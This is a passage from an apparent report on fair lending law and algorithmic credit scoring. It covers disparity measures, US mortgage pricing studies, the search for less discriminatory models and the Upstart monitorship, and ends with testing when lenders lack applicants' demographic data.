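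CDD has a practical advantage in lending because it doesn't require repayment data, which lenders lack for the applicants they refused. It also follows an approach the Court of Justice endorsed in *Seymour-Smith*, comparing the proportions of both groups who could and could not meet the condition. Courts have often looked only at the people disadvantaged. In several sex discrimination cases they asked whether most of those people were women, which works when women are half the population but not for small minorities. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees that disadvantages all ten Black employees. If it also disadvantages ten white employees, Black people are no longer a majority of those affected, and the company passes the test.

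CDD has a weaker form of the same fault. Suppose group B made up only 10% of the 2,000 applicants and the overall approval rates were still 82% and 53%. The unconditional disparity would fall from 33 points to 16, even though each member of group B would be as likely to get a loan as before. The measure still has the correct sign, but its size is hard to compare across groups or lenders. Reporting approval rates for each group within each income band avoids the problem.

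Another objection is that European law puts the burden of justifying a disadvantage on the lender. If the claimant's statistic already conditions on income, the claimant concedes part of the lender's defence and starts with a gap of 6 points instead of 33, before anyone has shown that income mattered. A tester who reports both figures leaves it to the lender to show this.

Lenders also have some discretion over which factor to use. Wachter and colleagues accept that developers may pick the variables that suit them, but argue that publishing the figures would at least open the choice to debate. They leave courts to decide which factors are reasonable and how much disparity is too much. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, trained several models under fairness constraints to see whether developers could reduce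 bias and still leave room for such judgements, and they describe their results as preliminary. CDD is best regarded as a good way to present evidence, but it cannot establish unlawful discrimination on its own.

### Measures that take existing inequality as given

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, a later paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, divides fairness measures by how they treat the outcomes in the training data. A measure is "bias preserving" if a model that predicted those outcomes perfectly would always satisfy it. Equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration are all bias preserving, because a perfect model makes no errors for any group. Demographic parity and CDD are "bias transforming", because a perfect model can fail them when the groups' outcomes differ. The paper classifies 13 of the 20 measures in an earlier survey as bias preserving, two of them only if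 perfect prediction is possible without using the protected characteristic.

Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures for making decisions, though they accept both kinds for testing. Their legal argument starts from the aim of EU equality law, which is real equality of opportunity as well as identical treatment. Past data reflect unequal access to jobs, education and credit, and a model built to satisfy a bias-preserving measure will reproduce much of that inequality. A claimant could therefore establish a presumption of discrimination by showing historical disparity in the sector. The lender would then have to prove that its approach was necessary, and would find that hard if a bias-transforming measure could achieve the same aim with less harm.

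The argument is most convincing when the training data record human judgements. A model trained on a manager's past hiring decisions will learn the manager's prejudices, and equal error rates measured against those decisions show only that the model reproduces them equally accurately for each group. Earnest's student loan model has this problem. Massachusetts said the company had designed it partly to reproduce underwriters' earlier decisions.

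Most credit models predict repayment instead. Whether someone repaid is a fact about them, even if low wages or an expensive loan made repayment harder. A bank that refuses someone because they are likely to default has a reason that a prejudiced manager lacks. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that enforcing demographic parity in lending could push more people from disadvantaged groups into bankruptcy. The Consumer Credit Directive also requires lenders to grant credit only when the assessment indicates the borrower is likely to repay, so it is hard to argue that EU law favours equal approval rates.

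It is also doubtful whether historical disparity can establish a presumption of discrimination. In *Jyske Finans*, the case about extra identity checks for a car loan, the Court of Justice required a specific comparison of how the practice affected people. General evidence of inequality in a country's credit market would probably not meet that requirement. A court would also examine the model the lender applied to the claimant, and the measure developers used to check that model would matter only indirectly.

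Despite these objections, a lender can usefully report equal error rates to show that its mistakes fall evenly across groups, as measured against the repayment records it has. But those rates don't establish that the lender was entitled to treat the records as a neutral standard, and in Europe it may have to defend that choice.

### What default risk can excuse

Lenders usually justify a disparity by pointing to default risk. In Europe, limiting that risk is a legitimate aim, since refusing loans that people cannot repay protects both lender and borrower. Saving money is a weaker justification, and the UK's Equality and Human Rights Commission advises that cutting costs simply because it is cheaper to discriminate is not a legitimate aim. Wachter and colleagues leave open whether a bank may rely on income when doing so excludes some groups from the market. The lender's case should be strong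 if income predicts default among its own applicants and no rule that produces a smaller disparity predicts it as well.

American law has been less clear about profit unrelated to risk. Suppose a lender notices that some borrowers rarely compare offers and charges them more. Some fair-lending scholars argue that the business-need defence covers only creditworthiness, so it would not justify this practice. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much broader view in employment law, where it thinks a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. If a court applied that standard to mortgages, charging inattentive borrowers more might be allowed, and evidence about default risk would hardly matter.

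Even on the narrower view, researchers must decide what counts as risk before they can measure how much of a disparity it explains. Three American studies of mortgages and credit scores controlled for different factors. Their data are old, but their differences in method still matter.

### Equal risk and different prices

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2019), Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues looked for mortgages on which the lender carried no default risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies, guarantee many American home loans and charge the lender using a grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two loans in the same cell of the grid cost the lender the same to insure, so default risk cannot justify a difference in their interest rates.

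The study compared loans from 2009 to 2015 within each cell. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more than other borrowers on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points more on refinancing. On a $250,000 mortgage, those gaps come to about $198 and $90 in the first year. The researchers suggested that lenders charged more where competition was weak or borrowers shopped around less, and argued that neither was a lawful justification.

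The 2019 version estimated that online lenders' algorithms produced a gap about 40% smaller than that of face-to-face lenders. But the version published in 2022 found similar gaps at both kinds of lender for mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps at online lenders for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). It put the total cost to minority borrowers at over $450 million a year, down from $765 million in the earlier version.

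A comparison of interest rates that holds default risk constant can still miss part of the price, because borrowers can pay "points", an upfront fee that buys a lower rate. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo, 2021) used data on rates, points and fees for FHA-insured loans. It also found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher interest rates, but they paid less in points, and the two differences cancelled out. Lenders offered all groups the same menu of rates and points, and minority borrowers more often chose options with lower upfront costs.

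The second study shows that a gap in interest rates does not necessarily mean a gap in price, but it does not refute the first because the two cover different loans. Whether to control for points is partly a legal question. The lender has a good defence if borrowers chose freely, but if staff steered minority customers towards high-rate options, controlling for points would hide the practice a claimant wanted to challenge.

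The measured gap in approval decisions also depends on which factors researchers adjust for. The Boston Fed's study of applications from 1990 found that lenders refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants. After the researchers adjusted for finances, credit history and other factors, the gap fell from 18 percentage points to about 8. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Daniel Ringo, 2022) used much fuller data on applications from 2018 and 2019, including the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that do not use race. Credit scores, debts and similar factors explained most of the difference in refusals, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 points. Risk factors missing from the data accounted for at least some of that gap.

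The later study controlled for more factors, so the decline from 8 points to 2 does not measure progress. The small remaining gap is good evidence that loan officers rarely treated similar applicants very differently. It is weak evidence for or against disparate impact, because the researchers treated credit scores as a legitimate explanation, and a claimant might challenge the score itself.

### Who gains from a better model

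*Predictably Unequal?* (Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used data on more than nine million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall seriously behind within three years. It compared the predictions of a traditional statistical model with those of a machine learning model made of many decision trees, using the same borrowers and data for both. The study counted a borrower as a winner if the machine learning model gave them a lower estimated risk than the traditional model did.

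About 65% of white and Asian borrowers were winners, compared with about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The researchers then simulated a market in which lenders used each model to set interest rates. Machine learning increased the differences in rates both between and within racial groups. The differences within groups grew more for minority borrowers, so some of them gained a good deal while others lost.

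A more flexible model could produce this result by inferring borrowers' race from other inputs, or by describing the relationship between finances and default more accurately. To separate the two explanations, the researchers included race as an input to the models. This closed little of the accuracy gap between the traditional model and machine learning, so most of the improvement came from describing the relationship between finances and default more accurately.

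If the new model had gained its extra accuracy mainly by reconstructing race, that accuracy would have been a weak defence of the wider gap. Since most of it came from elsewhere, the lender can argue that the model priced risk more precisely. A claimant can reply that more precise pricing has limited value to the lender, and that another model might be nearly as accurate with a smaller gap.

The study covered only people who already had mortgages, so it could not directly show what would happen to those whom lenders had refused. In FinRegLab's more recent simulations, machine learning raised approval rates, which suggests a benefit that comparing interest rates among existing borrowers would miss. The two findings are compatible because a new model can bring more people into the market and also widen the differences in what they pay.

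Automation can improve Black-owned firms' access to credit even when no model predicts default better. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Sabrina Howell, Theresa Kuchler and colleagues studied US pandemic loans that private lenders made to small businesses. Black-owned firms obtained these loans mainly from automated online lenders, and traditional banks lent more to them after automating their own procedures. The government bore the credit risk, so default could not explain the difference. Machine learning's effect on racial gaps therefore depends partly on what it replaces, and comparing it with an older formula leaves out the effect of replacing human decisions.

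### When the credit file says less

In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson studied what happens when a lender knows less about one group. They linked credit records for tens of millions of Americans to demographic and mortgage data. Credit scores predicted default about 5% less accurately for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurately for people in the lowest fifth of incomes than for those with higher incomes.

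For example, suppose that in each of two groups, half the applicants have a 6% risk of default and half have a 20% risk, and that the lender rejects anyone whose estimated risk is above 12%. Group A has detailed credit files, so the lender can identify the applicants with a 6% risk and approve them. Group B's files contain too little information to tell the applicants apart, so the lender assigns everyone in the group the average risk of 13% and rejects them all.

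The groups are equally risky, and the lender's estimates are calibrated for both, since 13% of the people it rates at 13% would default. Yet half of the group B applicants it refuses have only half the risk it is willing to accept. With a cut-off of 14%, the thin files would help group B, because the lender would approve everyone in it. Poor information therefore hurts a group mainly when lenders are cautious and the group's average risk is close to or above the cut-off.

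Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better model would fix the inaccuracy. Most of it remained when they let models use group membership, so the main cause was the thin or uninformative files rather than the way the score combined the data. In their simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone removed about half the disparity in approval rates.

The 2026 results from Bakker and colleagues imply that adding race to a score would further lower the scores of reliable Black borrowers, so it is no substitute for fuller credit files. Better information about each person could help these borrowers, though it would also show that some borrowers are riskier than they now appear.

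A lender that refuses applicants with little credit history can truthfully say that people with the same estimated risk default at the same rate, whatever their group. That will satisfy a court that asks only whether the score predicts default, but a court that asks whether the refusals were necessary may want to know why the lender did not check rent payments or bank transactions first. Whether they were necessary depends on how much the extra data would have cost and how many more good borrowers it would have identified.

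## The search for a less discriminatory model

To decide whether a lender's refusals were necessary, a court has to compare the lender's model with others the lender could have used. A less discriminatory algorithm (LDA) is a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well as the existing one, with a smaller disparity between groups. Lawyers and computer scientists agree that such models often exist, but disagree about how hard a lender must look for one and how much accuracy it must give up.

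### Why equally accurate models can differ

No credit model predicts repayment perfectly, and two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. In the earlier statistical example, a lender had 1,000 applicants from each group, and its model approved 1,350 people who would repay and 150 who would default. A hypothetical second model would approve the same number of each.

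| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved, group A | 810 of 900 | 780 of 900 |
| Repayers approved, group B | 540 of 600 | 570 of 600 |
| Defaulters approved, group A | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Defaulters approved, group B | 120 of 400 | 135 of 400 |
| Approved in A and in B | 840 and 660 | 795 and 705 |
| AIR | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The lender makes 1,500 loans and has 150 defaults with either model, so it earns the same profit if all the loans are alike. The second model has a much better adverse impact ratio. But of the applicants who would repay, it approves 87% in group A and 95% in group B, whereas the first model approves 90% in both. A tester who cared about equal opportunity would call the second model more discriminatory. American writers on less discriminatory alternatives usually compare overall approval rates.

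Multiplicity, the existence of many equally accurate models, arises because developers make many choices that hardly affect accuracy but change the results for applicants near the cut-off. Examples include which past borrowers to sample and how complex to let the model become. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that debates about fairness and accuracy tend to assume that there is a single correct model and that any change to it must therefore make predictions worse. If many models are equally accurate, a lender can almost certainly find one with a smaller disparity than its first, though perhaps not much smaller.

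The third step of a disparate-impact claim depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative practice exists. Courts have seldom reached that step in lending cases. Someone has to think of an alternative to an ordinary policy, but a model's developer produces and discards dozens of alternatives in the normal course of work.

### Methods of searching

In a drop-one search, the analyst removes one input, refits the model, records its accuracy and AIR, then restores the input and moves on to the next. The analyst then picks the version with the highest AIR among those that are accurate enough. This was the usual method at the lenders studied in *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026). It would have worked on the invented model that inferred sex from phone type and time of application, because either input is harmless without the other. It fails when several inputs carry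 the same information. If the analyst removes postcode, for example, the model may recover it from house prices and commuting distance. Testing every combination of 50 inputs instead would mean fitting more than a quadrillion models.

In a broader search, the developer trains hundreds or thousands of candidate models, varying the inputs, the sample, the settings or the random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices). The developer discards any model that is not accurate enough, then compares the disparities of the rest on borrowers left out of the training data. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing different types of model first, which even a small lender can do cheaply.

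Lenders object that such a search could go on indefinitely. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when to stop. The lender first decides what one more model costs to train and what each point of reduced disparity is worth. After training each model, the lender calculates an upper limit on the improvement to expect from the next, which is correct with high probability. The lender stops when training another model would cost more than an improvement of that size is worth. On public credit and housing data, the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and several searches needed fewer than ten. The rule covers only repetitions of one training procedure, so a claimant could still argue that the lender should have tried different inputs.

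The developer can also build fairness into training. An ordinary model minimises its prediction errors on past loans. With a fairness term, it minimises

prediction error + *λ* × disparity,

where *λ* sets how much weight the disparity receives. At zero the result is the ordinary model, and raising *λ* usually narrows the gap at a growing cost in accuracy. In a version called adversarial debiasing, a second model tries to guess each borrower's group from the first model's predictions, and training penalises the first model whenever the guesses succeed. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents this as the online lender's own approach to finding alternatives.

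Reweighing changes the training data instead. It counts some past borrowers more heavily than others, so that group membership and repayment are unrelated in the weighted data. In the example above, each repayer from group B would count as 1.25 people and each defaulter from group B as 0.625, while each defaulter from group A would count as 2.5. Both groups would then appear to repay 75% of the time, although the true figures are 90% for group A and 60% for group B. The method suits a lender that distrusts its records, but if the records are right, it makes the model understate one group's risk.

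Samad and colleagues work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing over the 2026 change to Regulation B. They report that a related technique, distribution matching, cut racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy.

### An exact search

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can prove no better model exists, which none of these other methods can do. It applies to models that add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total is above a cut-off. It looks for the weights that minimise the gap between groups in the share of repayers refused. The new model must not refuse a larger share of repayers overall, or approve a larger share of defaulters, than the lender's current model.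 Gillis and colleagues set both limits because a model can keep the same overall accuracy while replacing cheap mistakes with expensive ones.

The program gives each past borrower a variable that equals 1 if the model decides their case wrongly and 0 if it decides correctly. A standard solver divides the possible weights into regions and discards any region whose best possible result is worse than that of a model it has already found. It reports the best model so far, with its gap, and the smallest gap that any remaining model could achieve. When the two gaps are equal, no model of this kind can do better on the data.

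A claimant can use the result to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and a lender can use it to show that none exists among models of the same type with the same inputs. A model of another type or with other inputs might still have a smaller gap.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, one for each combination of three datasets, two types of baseline model and three sets of market conditions. The solver found the provably best model within an hour in 14 of them. In one audit, on home equity credit data from the scoring company FICO, the model it found reduced the gap between applicants with thin credit files and everyone else from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3.

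### How much accuracy to give up

Suppose a lender's baseline model has an AUC of 0.760 and an AIR of 0.72. A search produces two alternatives, one with an AUC of 0.758 and an AIR of 0.81, and the other with an AUC of 0.745 and an AIR of 0.88. The lender's tolerance is the share of the baseline AUC it will give up.

| Tolerance | Lowest acceptable AUC | Alternative at 0.758 (AIR 0.81) | Alternative at 0.745 (AIR 0.88) |
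|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.7600 | Fails | Fails |
| 1% | 0.7524 | Qualifies | Fails |
| 2% | 0.7448 | Qualifies | Qualifies |

With zero tolerance, the lender keeps its baseline and can report that it found no viable alternative. With a 1% tolerance, it has one candidate, and with a 2% tolerance, the fairer model qualifies by a margin of 0.0002.

Whether a model falls within a percentage tolerance also depends on the scale used to measure the loss. The baseline's AUC is only 0.26 above the 0.5 of random guessing. Measured against that 0.26, the fairer model loses almost 6%, so a 2% tolerance would exclude it.

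No American regulator has set a figure for how much performance a lender should give up to use a fairer model. Some of the lenders in Black and colleagues' interviews chose the fairest model within 1% or 2% of the best one's performance. A former regulator recalled several companies that accepted no loss, and an outside adviser described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Some lenders measured performance by AUC and others by simple accuracy or forecast losses in dollars, so two lenders with the same percentage may have different standards.

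Another adviser asked why a lender that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity. This is a good question for a lender that refuses any such loss. If the lender answers that it tolerates the decline only because retraining is expensive, it has accepted that other considerations can justify some loss of accuracy.

### Gains that disappear on new data

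A search picks the model that looks fairest on a particular set of borrowers, so part of its advantage may be luck. When Gillis and colleagues checked their alternatives on borrowers the solver had not used, the gap between groups was still smaller than the baseline's in 15 of 18 audits, but the accuracy limits often failed to hold. In all 12 audits on the FICO data and a set of 1,000 German loans, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters than the baseline did. In one German audit it approved 62% of them, compared with the baseline's 34%, which would give a lender good reason to reject it.

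*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) reports a test of the simpler method of retraining many times. The researchers trained 10,000 versions of each model and took a random sample of up to 100. From that sample, they chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of people, then measured its gap on another set. They repeated the sampling and testing 2,000 times.

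On US census data, where the task was to predict who earned over $50,000, the gains held on new data. One kind of tree-based model reduced the gap by about 1 point and became slightly more useful. Single decision trees reduced it by 4.5 points. On the German loans, none of the methods produced a statistically significant reduction on new data. The dataset was small and the original gap was narrow, so any reduction would have been small and hard to distinguish from chance. A lender with a small loan book could have the same problem.

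The same paper explains why a court cannot define an LDA by measured results alone. A claimant could write a rule that approves exactly those past borrowers who repaid, plus everyone who applied after the lender launched its model. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the first set and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for judging new applicants. Developers normally catch this problem by testing on held-back data, but by the time of a trial the claimant may have seen all of it. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an LDA as a model that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate and significantly less disparate in future. Deciding what is reasonable requires judgment, and one reason to doubt an alternative is that it is far more complex than the original.

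The choice of data also affects whether the lender is at fault. Suppose two models look identical during development, the lender picks one, and a year of applications shows that the other would have had a smaller gap. It would be unfair to blame the lender for a difference it could not have seen. But a court deciding which model the lender should use from now on would want the newer data.

Laufer and colleagues also examined the defence that accuracy makes disparity unavoidable. They proved that this is true only of models above a certain level of accuracy, which real credit models rarely reach. In the example with 2,000 applicants, suppose a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses three. The lender's model earns 1,350 − (3 × 150), or 900 units. A lender that knew who would repay could approve 600 repayers from each group, earn 1,200 units and have an AIR of 1. A model could therefore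 be both fairer and more profitable than the lender's, though no lender has the information to build one that predicts repayment perfectly.

Finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, but Laufer and colleagues proved that a lender with full information about the population could find a model arbitrarily close to it. Lenders therefore can't use this difficulty as an excuse for not searching, though the proofs don't show that any particular lender can find a better model using its own records.

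### The case for a duty to search

In their paper on the legal duty, Black and colleagues argue that a lender should have to search for a less discriminatory model before it launches one with a disparate impact. A claimant usually lacks the data, money and expertise to search, while the developer is already comparing candidates for accuracy and can compare their disparities with little extra work. They would add the duty to the second step of a claim, arguing that a lender can hardly call a model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. The claimant could still propose an alternative at the third step.

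A lender would need a way to estimate which demographic groups its applicants belong to, test for disparities, search for less discriminatory models, and decide when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. What counts as reasonable would depend on the lender's resources, industry practice and the size of the disparity. At a minimum, the lender should make any change that pays for itself, and it could not reject an alternative because of money already spent on the old model.

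The legal history gives this some support. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeal court required an employer to show that no acceptable alternative would have served its purpose with less racial effect. After *Albemarle*, the worker generally had to prove that an alternative existed. The 1978 employment guidelines nevertheless called for employers to look for alternatives when they validated a test. In credit, the Federal Reserve Board proposed a comment in 1994 that would have required business necessity "with no less discriminatory alternative", then withdrew it the next year after objections.

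That record shows that the duty would not be new, but also that regulators have considered the idea and backed away from it. When HUD put the burden on claimants in 2013, it reasoned that neither side should have to prove a negative. A duty to make a reasonable search would partly address this concern, because the lender would have to prove only what it did.

The law is also unclear about how much cost a lender must accept when adopting an alternative. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while HUD has rejected that standard for housing. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB challenged policies that let car dealers add to customers' interest rates. It named three alternatives, each of which would have cost the companies some interest revenue. Black and colleagues define an LDA as equally accurate to show that the duty would work even under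 the strictest reading of the law, but they do not think the law requires equal accuracy.

Black and colleagues would let a claimant use a model that the lender tried and rejected as evidence that the lender knew of a fairer option. But Laufer and colleagues found that an honest search often rejects the model that later proves fairest. In the German experiment, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data less than 2% of the time. The fair course is to judge the lender on its own test results at the time. If those results showed that a rejected model was accurate and clearly fairer, the lender should have to explain its choice.

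### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart uses machine learning and data beyond the usual credit file to assess borrowers. After concerns about discrimination, it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let an independent monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, examine its model.

The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), the monitor found no disparities in pricing and no close proxies for protected groups, so the model would have passed a check of its inputs alone.

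The monitor then searched for alternatives by trying different combinations of inputs and adjusting the model's settings. Upstart measured performance by how well the model predicted both default and early repayment. The monitor reasoned that an alternative served Upstart's purpose if its performance fell within that measurement's margin of error, because Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty about its own model. In September 2022 the monitor reported a model that would probably have qualified, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete.

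Upstart and the monitor never agreed on the test. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models," but accepted nearly all the other recommendations. The monitorship ended with Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the fourth and final report.

Black and colleagues conclude that the company should have searched first, since outsiders with its cooperation needed most of two years. They are right about the delay. The monitor's standard is harder to defend, because a margin of error shows how precisely a lender has measured performance and shrinks as the lender collects more data.

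With 10,000 past loans and 1,000 defaults, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.760 extends about 0.015 either way, so the alternative at 0.745 would fall just inside it. With a million loans and the same default rate, the interval would extend only 0.0015 either way, and even the alternative at 0.758 would fall outside it. Lenders with the most data would then have the weakest duty. It would make more sense to run both models on the same borrowers, estimate the loss in dollars and ask whether the lender accepts losses of that size for other reasons.

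### Results from one European lender

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (July 2026), Alcarva tested several methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The twelve-month default rate was 15.2%. The study compared a disadvantaged group, defined by both ethnicity and socioeconomic position, with other applicants.

A traditional scoring model without sensitive inputs had an AUC of 0.734 and an AIR of 0.67. A neural network, a more flexible kind of machine learning, raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the AIR to 0.58. Reweighing raised the AIR to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing produced an AIR of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765.

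Reweighing reduced the AUC by 1.4% to 1.5%, so a lender with a 1% tolerance would have rejected it and one with a 2% tolerance would have accepted it. Adversarial debiasing loses 3.4% of the AUC compared with the neural network, more than either tolerance allows, but it is more accurate and far less disparate than the traditional model. A lender that upgrades from a scorecard could therefore improve both accuracy and disparity, as long as no one requires the most accurate model available.

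Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. The figures support that for this lender, but they come from a single company, and the failures on the German loans show that results from one dataset may not hold for another.

### Whether the search is itself disparate treatment

Every search for an LDA uses information about race or sex at some stage. Critics argue that a lender that chooses a model because of its results by race is treating people differently because of race. In the first table, the second model approves 45 more people from group B and 45 fewer from group A. Some of the group A applicants it refuses would have received a loan if the lender had not looked at the disparity.

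People who hold this view usually cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ended racial preferences in college admissions. Black and colleagues reply that the case rested on a constitutional rule that does not apply directly to private companies. They add that the colleges weighed each applicant's race, whereas a lender that compares finished models judges every applicant by the same model and never considers their race when deciding.

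*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is a harder case for lenders. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had passed. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to all groups. By analogy, a lender is in a stronger legal position if it searches for a less discriminatory model before launch, when no applicant has yet earned a result that the change could take away.

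The legal risk also depends on the method. Choosing among finished models is the safest because race affects none of the weights. Adding a fairness term to training uses past borrowers' race to set the weights, although the finished model does not need to be given an applicant's race. Black and colleagues concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns, and many of the lenders interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* avoided such methods for that reason. Setting a separate cut-off for each racial group carries the most risk. The law therefore gives lenders a reason to prefer the safest methods, which are often the least effective.

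The 2026 version of Regulation B makes the objection somewhat stronger, because it also covers proxies that a lender uses to favour a group. Retraining the same model with different random seeds adds no criterion that could be called a proxy, but it would be harder for a lender to defend adding an input mainly because it correlates with race and raises group B's scores. The repeal of the effects test also weakens the defence left open in *Ricci*, because a car lender can no longer cite Regulation B as the source of the liability it was trying to avoid. It would have to rely on state law or on its own reading of ECOA.

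### What remains of the duty

No federal regulation has ever required lenders to search the way Black and colleagues proposed. A CFPB official called rigorous searches "a critical component" of fair-lending compliance, but such remarks were not formal policy. Since the 2026 rule, Regulation B has given lenders no reason to look for a less discriminatory model, and the courts have not yet decided whether ECOA itself gives them one.

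The Fair Housing Act still gives mortgage lenders a practical reason to find a less discriminatory model before a claimant does. State disparate-impact rules, such as New Jersey's, do the same for other loans.

State consumer protection law may require lenders to accept a greater loss of accuracy than disparate impact law does. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, argue that a ban on unfair practices differs from disparate impact because it weighs the harm to consumers against the benefits. Under that test, an alternative model that spared many people a needless refusal would not automatically be ruled out for being slightly less accurate. But seven states exempt most lenders from their consumer protection statutes.

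European law comes closer to the duty Black and colleagues want, because the EU's race and sex directives require the lender to prove that its practice is necessary. A lender with an AIR of 0.67 would struggle to prove this if a claimant could show that reweighing the lender's data would raise the ratio to 0.85 while lowering AUC by 0.011.

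## Testing when the lender does not know applicants' race or other sensitive traits

Reweighing a lender's data, like the other ways of searching for a fairer model, works only if someone knows or can estimate each borrower's group. Lenders often lack this information, partly because the law restricts collecting it. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run fairness audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to provide it, or the records are inconsistent.

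Without group data, approval figures show very little about a disparity. The invented lender approved 700 of its 1,000 applicants. Suppose it knows that 400 applicants belong to group B but not which ones. It could have approved as few as 100 of them or as many as 400, so group B's approval rate is between 25% and 100%.

### What lenders may ask applicants

Regulation B generally prohibits American lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is for mortgages. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, lenders must request monitoring information when a home secures the loan, and the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many of them to report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. This is why so many American studies of lending discrimination use mortgage data. Separate rules cover the owners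 of some small businesses.

A car lender or card issuer can ask about these characteristics for a "self-test" of its compliance. It must tell applicants that they need not answer, that the purpose is to monitor compliance with ECOA, and that federal law prohibits discriminating based on their answer or refusal to answer. A lender may also collect the data under an agreement with an enforcement agency. Regulation B's ban applies to asking, so it does not stop a lender from estimating race from information it already has.

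In Europe, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in EU or national law. Special category data covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination* distinguishes this data from the characteristics that equality law protects. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list, so a European lender can usually test for disparities by sex and age using the titles and dates of birth it already holds.

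Article 9 also applies to estimates of ethnicity. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation count as special category data, and the same reasoning should apply to ethnicity inferred from a surname. The UK is more permissive. Its Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, as long as they do not use the data to make decisions about individuals.

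### Veale and Binns's three proposals

The best-known response to this problem is *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017). Writers sometimes credit it to Veale and Edwards, who published "Slave to the Algorithm?" the same year.

Most research on fairness assumed that developers had data on people's race or sex. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) notes that the fairness toolkits from Microsoft, IBM, Google and LinkedIn also require demographic data. Veale and Binns argued that many organisations lack this data for legal, institutional or commercial reasons, and may also lack the knowledge to recognise a fairness problem. They proposed three ways to make up for these gaps.

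A **trusted third party** can hold the sensitive data so that the lender never sees it. For example, a charity could collect applicants' ethnicity, receive coded records of the lender's decisions, and calculate the approval rate for each group. The third party can also help build a fairer model. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes third parties that advise on the model's design, or that anonymise the training data and make it less biased before the lender receives it.

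Of the three proposals, only this one can measure a disparity directly, and it can also compare error rates if the lender supplies repayment records. But the result depends on who answers. Suppose the lender approves 840 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 660 of 1,000 from group B, and the charity writes to all of them after the decision. If 60% reply, except among refused applicants from group B, of whom only 20% do, the approval rates among those who reply are 84% for group A and 85% for group B, which hides the real gap of 18 points. Asking before the decision would prevent this particular error. The lender also cannot check or correct labels it never sees, and each additional organisation that holds the data adds a security risk.

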